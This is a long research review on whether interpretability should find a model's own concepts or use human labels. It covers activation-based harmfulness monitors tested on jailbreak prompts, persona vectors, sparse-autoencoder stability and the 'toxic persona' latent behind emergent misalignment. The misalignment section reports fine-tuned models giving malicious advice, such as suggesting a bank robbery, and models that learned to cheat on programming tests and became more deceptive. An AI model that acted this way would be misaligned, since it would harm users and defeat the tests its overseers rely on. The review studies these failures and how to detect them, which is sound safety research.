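$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The monitor flags the request if the mean of *s* over all layers is positive. The two averages came from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard reads the request and has no access to the chat model's activations.

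The table gives the percentage of prompts that each monitor classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. The prompts in the first three rows had jailbroken the model in question.

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with added suffixes | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
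| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. It trailed by the most on templates with Qwen2, where it missed nearly half of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard missed fewer than one in ten.

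These scores measure agreement with the label, and in every row the model's reply contradicted the label, so a high score means that the harmfulness variable predicted the model's behaviour poorly. Latent Guard marked as harmful 93.9% of the plain harmful requests that Llama 2 answered. Predicting that Llama 2 would refuse the requests marked as harmful and answer the rest would have been right for only 6.1% of these requests, and wrong for every harmless request that it refused.

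So the variable is useful because it can stay close to the label when the model's behaviour departs from it, which makes Latent Guard a good example of Nanda's kind of success. The commenter's argument requires a variable that matches the model's behaviour where the label fails to, and this one doesn't. Activations at the end of the whole input do follow refusal, but Zhao and colleagues report this as an average for groups of requests, not as accuracy on individual ones. Activations read that late may also reflect a decision the model has already made.

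Latent Guard did much worse on text unlike its 200 examples. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the version for Qwen2 caught 20% to 51% of the harmful texts in each category, compared with 50% to 94% for Llama Guard. When the researchers added a small number of labelled examples from the same dataset, such as 50 for sexual content, it caught 83% to 95%. The model's apparent concept of harm therefore depends heavily on which labelled examples went into the average.

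The version for Llama 2 caught at least 80% of the harmful texts in nearly every category without extra examples. But these tests contained no safe texts, so a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. On another dataset, ToxicChat, the same version recognised only 35% of the safe conversations as safe, while Llama Guard recognised 93%.

### Persona vectors

Other researchers have looked for variables that predict a model's general habits, such as flattery or malice. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues instructed a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations for the second set of replies from those for the first. The version in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) is:

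$$x = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}(P_i - N_i)$$

*P* and *N* are the activations for a pair of replies, averaged over each reply's tokens. The set *S* contains only pairs in which GPT-4.1-mini, another language model, scored the first reply at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and the second below 50. So persona vectors also need labels, but these labels describe the model's replies rather than the requests it receives.

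Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a range of datasets, including some whose only flaw was wrong answers to maths problems. They found that how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along the persona vector for a trait correlated with how strongly the model then showed that trait, at 0.76 to 0.97. The labels on the training data would have been little help in predicting this, since "incorrect" doesn't suggest that a model will become malicious. However, movement along the vectors for other traits also correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait, at 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the signal was not specific to that trait.

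The correlations were 0.75 to 0.83 when the researchers brought out a trait with prompts instead of fine-tuning. Most of that correlation came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, which anyone could have seen by reading the prompts.

Later studies use persona vectors more widely but add little evidence about prediction. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that scores along the vectors rose steadily as the trait level requested in the system prompt increased from 1 to 5. This shows that the scores reflect the instructions, but the model might still not follow those instructions in its replies. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It measures how strongly each model normally shows a trait and how much more strongly it does so when researchers steer it along the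 vector. This tests the effect of intervening, not whether the vector can predict what an undisturbed model will do.

All this work also depends on language models to judge the replies. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the two models tested, although its scores for a third model followed a pattern similar to GPT-4.1-mini's. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 86% to 97% of comparisons, but each comparison was between a reply that the judge had scored below 20 and one that it had scored above 70. Agreement on such clear cases doesn't show how reliable the judge is in the middle of the scale, where errors would also affect a correlation.

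### The toxic persona latent

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data contained only insecure code, so someone relying on a description of the data would have predicted only more insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on eight other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers, who work at OpenAI, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents:

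1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and recorded each latent's average activity.
2. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most.
3. They pushed the activations along each of these directions and kept the ten latents that best controlled malicious replies. Pushing forwards made the original model malicious, and pushing backwards made the fine-tuned models less so.
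4. They read the texts on which those ten latents were most active.

The most powerful of the ten latents was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona latent separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. This result is about sorting models into two groups, so it isn't comparable with the correlations for persona vectors. The researchers had also picked the latent because it rose in misaligned models. They used nine of these models for the ranking, so the latent's success on those models was partly a result of how they chose it.

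A harder test mixed good and bad training examples. The latent's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the resulting models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned replies appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see the latent as a possible early warning. It did warn of a problem in the training data, since a larger share of bad examples would have produced a misaligned model, but for the models trained on 5% bad data it was a false alarm, as far as anyone could measure.

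Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks showed a similar pattern. They scored 0% on the main test, but the latent was more active in them than in models that had not learned to cheat, and they were more deceptive in other tests. One of these tests checked whether a model would confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. Pushing GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction did not increase this behaviour, so the latent can indicate the behaviour without causing it.

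The latent also failed to predict one kind of misbehaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, it sometimes gave harmful replies even though the latent was not very active. Those replies were often barely coherent, and harmless human-written data produced nearly as many of them as bad data did. The researchers think this is a separate phenomenon. If so, a developer who relied on the latent alone would miss this source of harmful replies.

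The search for the latent was partly supervised, because the researchers used a grader's judgements of misalignment to choose ten latents out of 1,000. When they instead ranked the latents by activity on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three of the sarcasm latents still came in the top 100. A person would then have had to recognise their importance from descriptions. Wang and colleagues found SAEs faster for this work than simpler methods, which is a success for SAEs after the probing results. But they point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

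In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour examined the latents whose activity had fallen most. The latent with the largest fall is normally most active on the token that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring its activity brought both misaligned and incoherent replies below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that best restored alignment did little to make the original model malicious when steered in the opposite direction. A list of only the latents whose activity rose would have omitted these, although they matter just as much for repairing the model.

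### Predictions from outside the model

The 0% scores in these experiments came from sampling, in which researchers collect a model's replies and a grader judges them. Sampling can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a malicious reply once in every 1,000 attempts and the researchers collect 440 replies, ten for each of 44 prompts. The chance that they see no malicious reply at all is:

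$$0.999^{440} \approx 0.64$$

A latent's average activity can rise gradually long before a malicious reply appears. But the experiment's grader also counted only replies above a threshold, which discarded information about borderline cases. A stronger test of the replies would take more samples and record how bad each one was. It would also include questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, where the effect of 5% bad examples would presumably appear first. Wang and colleagues showed that the latent was more sensitive than their standard test, but they did not show that it would outperform the best test of the replies.

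The intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer are another source of evidence, though other models don't produce them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for giving bad advice, the models began to mention alternative characters, such as a "bad boy persona", in those steps. A reader could have noticed this without recording activations. OpenAI considers such text useful for understanding current reasoning models but warns that it may not remain so.

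In 2025, Sam, Finzi and Kolter compared internal and external predictors more directly, by using each to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it was confident, and trained a linear classifier on the probabilities of its replies. This classifier often did better than a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. The comparison was fair because both classifiers predicted the correctness of the same answers. The result is evidence against the need for activations, but it provides little evidence about whether knowing the right concept would help, because neither classifier identified a concept.

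Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned on the same record of that behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, such as predicting a property of the model's answer, but not on more complicated ones. The result suggests that a model's past replies do not contain everything relevant to its future ones. The extra information must be inside the model, but the experiment doesn't show that it takes the form of a concept people could find.

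Activations did help in one test of auditing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an AI agent that had to work out what a model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions, and it also received an analysis of how their activations differed on the first few tokens of random text. It did considerably better than agents that could only ask questions. The method needed no labels and no dictionary of latents, so simple differences in activations should be the baseline for SAEs on this task.

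### Texture and shape

Image recognition provides an older and clearer case where predicting a model's answers required knowing what it relied on. In ordinary photographs, an animal's shape and the texture of its skin or fur nearly always point to the same label. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures where shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two animals or objects in a picture, they chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, did so only 22% of the time.

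On ordinary photographs, a person could have predicted the network's answers by assuming that it recognised cats by either shape or texture. On the altered pictures, a person who assumed that it used shape, as people do, would usually have been wrong. The commenter expected the same pattern with harmful intent. A later study by Hermann and colleagues (2020) found that linear classifiers could read shape from the activations of networks that still mostly classified by texture. Someone who took a successful shape probe as evidence that the network classified by shape would therefore have made the wrong prediction.

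Geirhos and colleagues discovered the preference for texture from the networks' answers alone, without using activations. They needed a good guess about what the networks might be using and pictures that tested it. The equivalent test for harmful intent would use requests that separate dangerous subject matter from bad intentions. But texture was an easy alternative to think of, and researchers may not be able to list the alternatives to harmful intent.

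### Building a classifier from the model's concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a network that must reach its answer through named concepts. For example, it might score a picture for features such as "yellow legs", then calculate the species of bird from those scores. People, or a language model, usually choose the concepts in advance. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead took the concepts from an existing network.

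The researchers trained an SAE on the network's activations and showed GPT-4.1 ten pictures on which a latent was active and ten on which it was not. GPT-4.1 proposed a name for the concept that distinguished the two sets, then marked that concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures. The researchers trained a new layer to predict those marks from the original network's activations, and a linear classifier to predict the class from the concepts. To keep the explanations short, they limited the classifier so that an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the evidence for or against each class.

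| Source of the concepts | Bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own SAE latents | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| A language model, with labels from an object detector | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too expensive to run |
| A language model, with an earlier method | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| No bottleneck (the original network) | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

Bottlenecks built from the network's own concepts were the most accurate, though less accurate than the original network. When the researchers averaged over looser limits of 5 to 30 concepts, the lead over the second method shrank from 4.6 to 1.9 points for birds and from 8.2 to 2.9 points for skin lesions. So the choice of concepts matters most when the classifier can use only a few. Some of the concepts the language model suggested for skin lesions, such as "warm to the touch", were useless for pictures.

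These figures measure agreement with the dataset's labels. They don't show how well the bottleneck predicts the original network, which is what the commenter would want to know. On birds, the original network was right 76.7% of the time and the bottleneck 73.7%. With those accuracies, the two could agree on anywhere from about 50% of pictures, if they made their mistakes on different ones, to about 97%, if they were right on nearly the same pictures and made the same mistakes on the rest.

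The concepts in the finished bottleneck are also no longer entirely the network's own. The network supplied the list of concepts, but GPT-4.1 decided where each one applied. De Santis and colleagues trained the new layer on GPT-4.1's labels rather than the latents' activity because they regard each name as a hypothesis about what a latent represents. The best rival method differed in both where the concepts came from and who did the labelling, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

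A further problem is leakage, where a concept's score carries information unrelated to its name. In one test, De Santis and colleagues replaced the names with random words. Real names clearly did better with five or fewer concepts per decision, but random words did about as well with ten or more. When leakage occurs, a classifier can be accurate for reasons that don't appear in its list of concepts.

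*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", for example, a classifier may be unable to recognise reptiles unless information about scales gets in through another concept. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to match the labels and let experts correct the concept scores, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to work out the classifier's answer from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list would prevent this even without leakage.

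In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect when a list of concepts lacks one that the network uses. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. A traveller who goes underground gets closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

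Their test compares the signs of three relationships. The two distances are negatively related to each other, and each is negatively related to depth. Multiplying the two relationships with depth gives a positive number, which conflicts with the negative relationship between the distances. Parisini and colleagues call such a conflict frustration. In 50 pairs of simulations, they found more frustration on a round Earth than on a flat one when they gave more weight to directions that affected a trained network's predictions. With ordinary geometry, the difference was not statistically significant. They could detect the missing concept only when they considered what the network used as well as what it represented.

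A developer may remove a concept even when it is on the list. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also builds a bottleneck from SAE latents, but uses a language model to give low scores to "shortcuts", such as concepts that describe the background. This makes sense for a classifier that should work on new pictures. But if the original network recognises cows partly by the grass around them, the filter removes the concept that would have predicted its mistakes.

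### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies tests whether a model's own concept of harm predicts its refusals better than the labels do. Latent Guard and Llama Guard were tested on the same prompts, but they were scored against labels and had very different amounts of training. The toxic persona latent predicted behaviour, but it was compared only with a single sampling test. The bottlenecks had the same limit on concepts, but nobody compared their answers with the original network's.

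A direct test could start by recording one chat model's replies to a large set of requests. Researchers would then fit several predictors to the same replies:

- the human label;
- a classifier that reads only the words of the request;
- a linear probe trained on refusals;
- a few SAE latents, or a harmfulness direction like the one Zhao and colleagues found;
- another language model that has seen examples of past replies.

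A test would compare the predictors on requests from new sources, including many where the label and the reply disagree. The predictors that use activations should read them before the formatting tokens, so that they can't just detect a decision to refuse. If the latents or the harmfulness direction predicted the new replies best, the commenter's argument would have the evidence it now lacks. If the text classifier or the other language model did as well, knowing the concept would not improve prediction on those requests.

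The researchers could then fine-tune the chat model and test the same predictors again without refitting them. The results with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 suggest that a harmfulness direction would predict poorly in this second test, because fine-tuning changed how the models responded to harmful requests but barely changed the direction. To stay accurate after fine-tuning, a predictor would have to include the step from harmfulness to refusal as well as the concept of harmfulness.

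## Does a model have a fixed set of concepts to find?

The argument for targeting a model's own concepts assumes that the model has a definite set of concepts that some method can recover. If two equally good dictionaries for the same model list different concepts, a researcher who finds "schmarmful intent" in one of them can't tell whether the concept belongs to the model or only to that dictionary.

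### The same training, different latents

A simple check is to train the same SAE more than once, changing only the seed, which determines the random numbers its weights start from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Every latent has two directions, one that the encoder uses to detect it and one that the decoder adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

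Two SAE training runs on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their latents. Two runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one of them. Latents were more stable with an older SAE design and with smaller dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched across seeds in SAEs with just 15 latents, but so few latents can cover only very broad categories.

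The latents that appeared in only one run were often easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a latent is one of the model's basic concepts. Likewise, a latent for harmful intent could be missing from one SAE and present in another trained in the same way.

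How much this matters depends on what the unstable latents do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This is much higher than 42%, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the comparison used only the decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

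The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in activity, but removing the unstable ones still worsened its predictions much less. So the latents that recur also tend to matter more for the model's predictions, although this result is about groups and doesn't show that any particular stable latent matters.

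Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided that region along different directions. Similarly, two maps of a town can both locate every building but have no axis in common, if one measures distances to the north and east and the other measures them to the north-east and north-west. Some concepts may be like this. Researchers have found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no natural pair of axes. In such cases, the region can be a fact about the model even if the individual latents are not.

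In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the SAE trained on the least data gave reconstructions nearly as good as the reference's, and its best single latent predicted human labels about as well. Two dictionaries with mostly different latents can therefore get similar scores on a test like the one for harmful intent, so the score is weak evidence of which is closer to the model's concepts.

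### Latents that split and latents with gaps

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide the same concept more or less finely. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a harmless example in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which had one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a small "l". Anyone who wants a single category can combine the two latents.

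They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they named feature absorption. One latent seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't activate on some of these words, including "short", even though the model could identify that word's first letter. A separate latent for "short" carried that information instead.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. The word "short" starts with "S", so an accurate dictionary would need two active latents for it. The SAE can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short".

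| | Active latents for "sand" | Active latents for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "Starts with S" | "Starts with S" and "short" |
| With absorption | "Starts with S" | "Short", whose direction now includes "starts with S" |

Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction any worse. Let *p* be the share of tokens with only the broad feature, *q* the share with both features, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If each feature has a strength of 1, the average penalty from the two latents is:

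$$p + q(2 - \delta)$$

If 20% of tokens have only the broad feature and 5% have both, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. Training therefore favours a dictionary whose broad feature doesn't fire on the tokens that have both. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Ghosh and colleagues later found that more training data did not reliably reduce it.

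Interventions showed that the model had no such gap. When Chanin and colleagues set the latent for "short" to zero, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. They then used a linear probe trained on human labels to find the "starts with S" direction, removed that direction from the latent, and repeated the test. This time, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model was using the direction the probe had learned, which the SAE had split between two latents. In this case, the labels identified the model's own concept more accurately than the SAE did.

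Absorption could also produce something that looks like schmarmful intent. Suppose an SAE's latent for harmful requests doesn't activate on requests about poison because a latent for poison has absorbed them. The harm latent would match the labels on most prompts and differ on a few, as the commenter imagined, but the exceptions would come from the SAE. The model's replies could help tell the two cases apart. If the model still refuses requests about poison when the harm latent is inactive, but complies once the harm direction is removed from the poison latent, then the model's concept probably covers poison.

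Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, conclude that no size of SAE gives a complete list of basic concepts. When they copied latents from a large SAE into a small one, some of them improved it, so the small SAE had missed something. They also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of a larger SAE and found that many of the larger SAE's latents broke down into combinations of simpler ones. In one example from this line of work, a latent for "Einstein" separated into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". They recommend choosing whichever size suits the task, which is sensible for exploring a model but doesn't help determine whether the model has a concept of Einstein.

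### Concepts in the data that the model never learned

An SAE learns from a collection of texts as well as from a model, so its latents may describe the texts. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a language model trained without Wikipedia articles and an SAE trained on that model's activations for texts that include them. The SAE will probably have latents for Wikipedia's citation format or its neutral style, because they help summarise the activations. But the model's training would not have favoured a dedicated direction for either, since it included no Wikipedia articles.

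The objection in the comment applies to latents that exist only because something is common in the SAE's training data, not to concepts the SAE misses because that data lacked examples. Training the SAE on the model's original training data wouldn't fully solve this, since the model may not use every pattern that is common there.

In a second example, which concerns safety, an SAE trained on activations from a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk might have a latent that appears to represent strategic deception. But the model might be using a more general variable for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games might just have similar activations. Anyone who relied on the latent to detect deception would then miss cases outside the games. The latent would have the same weakness that the commenter on the harmful-intent experiment saw in labels.

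Both examples are hypothetical, and the first may underestimate what models learn. Other encyclopedias have a neutral style too, so the model could have learned to recognise that style without Wikipedia. Interventions might show whether a latent affects the output, but they can also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In a stricter test proposed in the comment, someone would receive five real latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and would have to pick out the real ones by studying the model without its dataset. This is possible in small artificial networks, because their weights are visibly arranged around the features.

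The choice of data can matter in practice too. When Smith and colleagues fine-tuned their SAEs on chats, the best latents scored closer to the dense probe, although the chat model itself did not change. The new latents may have captured concepts that the original SAEs missed, or they may have fitted the patterns of chat data more closely. Either could explain the higher score against the labels.

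### Testing a dictionary by what it can change

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found a way to test SAEs without a list of the model's true concepts. They used the sentence-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next (Anna, in the earlier example), the name that appears twice (Tom), and which of the two comes first.

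They then built what they call a supervised feature dictionary, with one direction for each possible value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Anna" is the average of the activations for all sentences with that answer, minus the average for all sentences. The dictionary approximates any sentence's activations *a* by adding three directions to the overall average:

$$\hat{a} = \text{mean}(a) + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

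The researchers changed the answer from Anna to Mary by subtracting one direction and adding another. They checked whether GPT-2 predicted the same word as it did with the activations from a sentence that contained Mary. This set the standard for SAEs, which had to produce the same change by altering only two latents. The researchers let the SAE use whichever latents worked best, so no latent had to match a human attribute. Older SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, but two newer designs came close. But those SAEs were trained on sentences written for this task, and SAEs of the older type trained on general text did even worse.

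Makelov and colleagues also had to rule out a trivial way for an SAE to pass. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of names and order. A single latent would then describe each sentence perfectly, but swapping it would change the answer only by replacing everything else too. They therefore measured how much of the original activations each edit removed.

This method combines the two sides of the debate. People choose the attributes, as they choose labels, but earlier work had shown that GPT-2's attention heads use these attributes, and the test measures effects on the model's output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the attributes themselves is a central limitation. This limitation would be greater for harmful intent, because nobody has traced in comparable detail how a chat model decides to refuse.

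### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model could have a fixed set of concepts even though its SAEs disagree. All three also worked on *Position*, which defended SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts. They start from a single assumption about how a model represents a text *x*:

$$f(x) = Az(x)$$

Here *f(x)* is the list of numbers that represents the text. Each column of the matrix *A* gives one feature's direction, and *z(x)* records how strongly each feature is present. There may be far more features than numbers in the list, but at most *K* features are active in any text. Peng and colleagues also assume that different combinations of a few features produce clearly different activations, which makes it possible to recover *z(x)* from *f(x)*.

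If these assumptions hold and the texts cover every combination of *K* features in enough variety, no other dictionary can describe the texts as efficiently. Any dictionary that describes every text exactly must allow at least *K* features per text. If it has fewer features in total than the original, it must use at least twice as many for some texts. If *K* is 30, for example, a dictionary with just one feature fewer would need at least 60 for some text. A dictionary with the same total number of features and the same limit per text must be the original in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the features in the original dictionary atomic.

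They explain the idea with a person who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. If this person had a very small vocabulary, they might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word. But to describe a tree in a field, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the unwanted part. That makes two words, the same number as "tree" and "sidewalk", and both are needed to describe one tree. Someone who describes many scenes therefore does better with "tree" and "sidewalk". This works only if trees sometimes appear without sidewalks, because a dictionary cannot separate two features that always occur together.

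None of this proves that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues admit that such a strong conclusion might even count as evidence against the assumption. They therefore derived a second result that can be tested. If the theory is right, an SAE that is too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones, and a larger SAE should recover more. SAEs of different sizes, or with different training data, would then disagree because each holds a different part of the same list. This leads to three predictions:

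1. Many features in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both sets.
3. A large enough SAE should recover both broad features and the narrower ones within them, even if the broad ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

The researchers tested these on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. At 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the SAE directions for the Google model and 69.4% for the Nvidia model had a match in each of the five larger sizes.

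To test the second prediction, the researchers compared SAEs trained on five different selections of text, one of which left out every dataset built from Wikipedia. Any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. As a baseline, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Most pairs of PCA runs on different selections shared no directions, and none shared more than 15%. So the SAEs' agreement isn't simply a result of using similar texts. But at least 41% of the directions in each comparison had no match, so some of them could still be the kind of latent at issue in the Wikipedia example.

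The third prediction is the most surprising because it implies that splitting and absorption should eventually reverse. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect text starting with "a", whatever the second letter. For three sizes of SAE, the table gives the share of examples on which the best such latent was active.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
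| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those cases. At the largest size, the narrow latents were still there, but the broad one covered nearly everything again. The dip in the broad latent's coverage disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per text as the largest. Absorption may therefore result partly from allowing SAEs too few active latents, which fits Chanin and colleagues' explanation.

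It is less clear how far these results apply to chat models. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which search engines use to find similar texts. It doesn't write replies, so it has no refusals to explain. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the activations between a language model's layers, where most of the evidence of instability comes from. They also compared sizes and datasets and set aside the question of seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds.

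The theory's guarantee is also weakest for rare concepts. It covers only features that are common compared with everything the SAE has no room for, and the number of these features can grow slowly as the SAE gets larger. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, an SAE has to be four times larger to double the number of features it is guaranteed to recover. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theory guarantees. Still, harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a model's concept of harmful intent may be one of the rarer features.

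Even a feature that appeared in every SAE might have no effect on what a model does. The last layers of Othello-GPT, for instance, still contain the state of the board even though it no longer affects the next move, and SAEs trained on those layers could find it every time.

### Would people and models share concepts anyway?

If a model's concepts depend mainly on the world it learns about, other learners should arrive at similar ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A container of gas has too many molecules for anyone to track, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict most of its effects on its surroundings. Anyone who deals with gases will find these quantities useful, so Wentworth expects people and AI systems to settle on much the same summaries, for gases and most other things.

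If he is right, human and model concepts are largely the same, and it matters much less which one interpretability targets. The negative results for SAEs would also be harder to excuse, because a defender could no longer suggest that the SAE had found the model's concept and the labels did not capture it.

Peng and colleagues see some support for this idea in their theory, since efficient descriptions of the same world should use the same features. They point to concepts such as "I", "river" and "to drink", which nearly all human languages have words for. They also compared the largest SAEs for their two embedding models and found about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activity correlated at 0.7 or higher, or about 8% of each dictionary. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gave about 27,000 pairs, or 21%. The matching latents included ones for trade tariffs, code comments and the plant genus milkvetch.

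Agreement between two models is weaker evidence about people's concepts, because companies train language models on much of the same text and the models could share concepts that people don't have. In *The Grounding Gap*, for instance, the models' answers matched each other more closely than they matched people's answers.

Harmful intent is also a harder case than temperature or rivers, because people disagree about what it covers. A model could have the ordinary concepts of poison, weapons and deception and still combine them differently from the people who wrote a benchmark. The natural abstraction hypothesis would then be true of those concepts but would be little help in predicting how the model combines them, which is where "harmful" and "schmarmful" intent differ.

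### Concepts without a word

If models have concepts of their own, people may have no words for them. An automatic description of a latent has to use existing vocabulary, so it may replace an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar one. In a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing new words. People would use some of these words to teach models precise human concepts and others to name concepts that models already have.

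Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that token. Hewitt and his co-authors trained one such word on example replies of a certain length. They could then use the word in a prompt to control the length of the model's replies.

In a follow-up later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain new words the models had learned. They tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word to see if it had the same effect. Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to people. For a word that stood for very short answers, one model gave the synonym "lack", and asking for a "lack" answer did make its replies shorter. A list of such synonyms would help someone predict the model's behaviour, but they still wouldn't know what the model associates with "lack".

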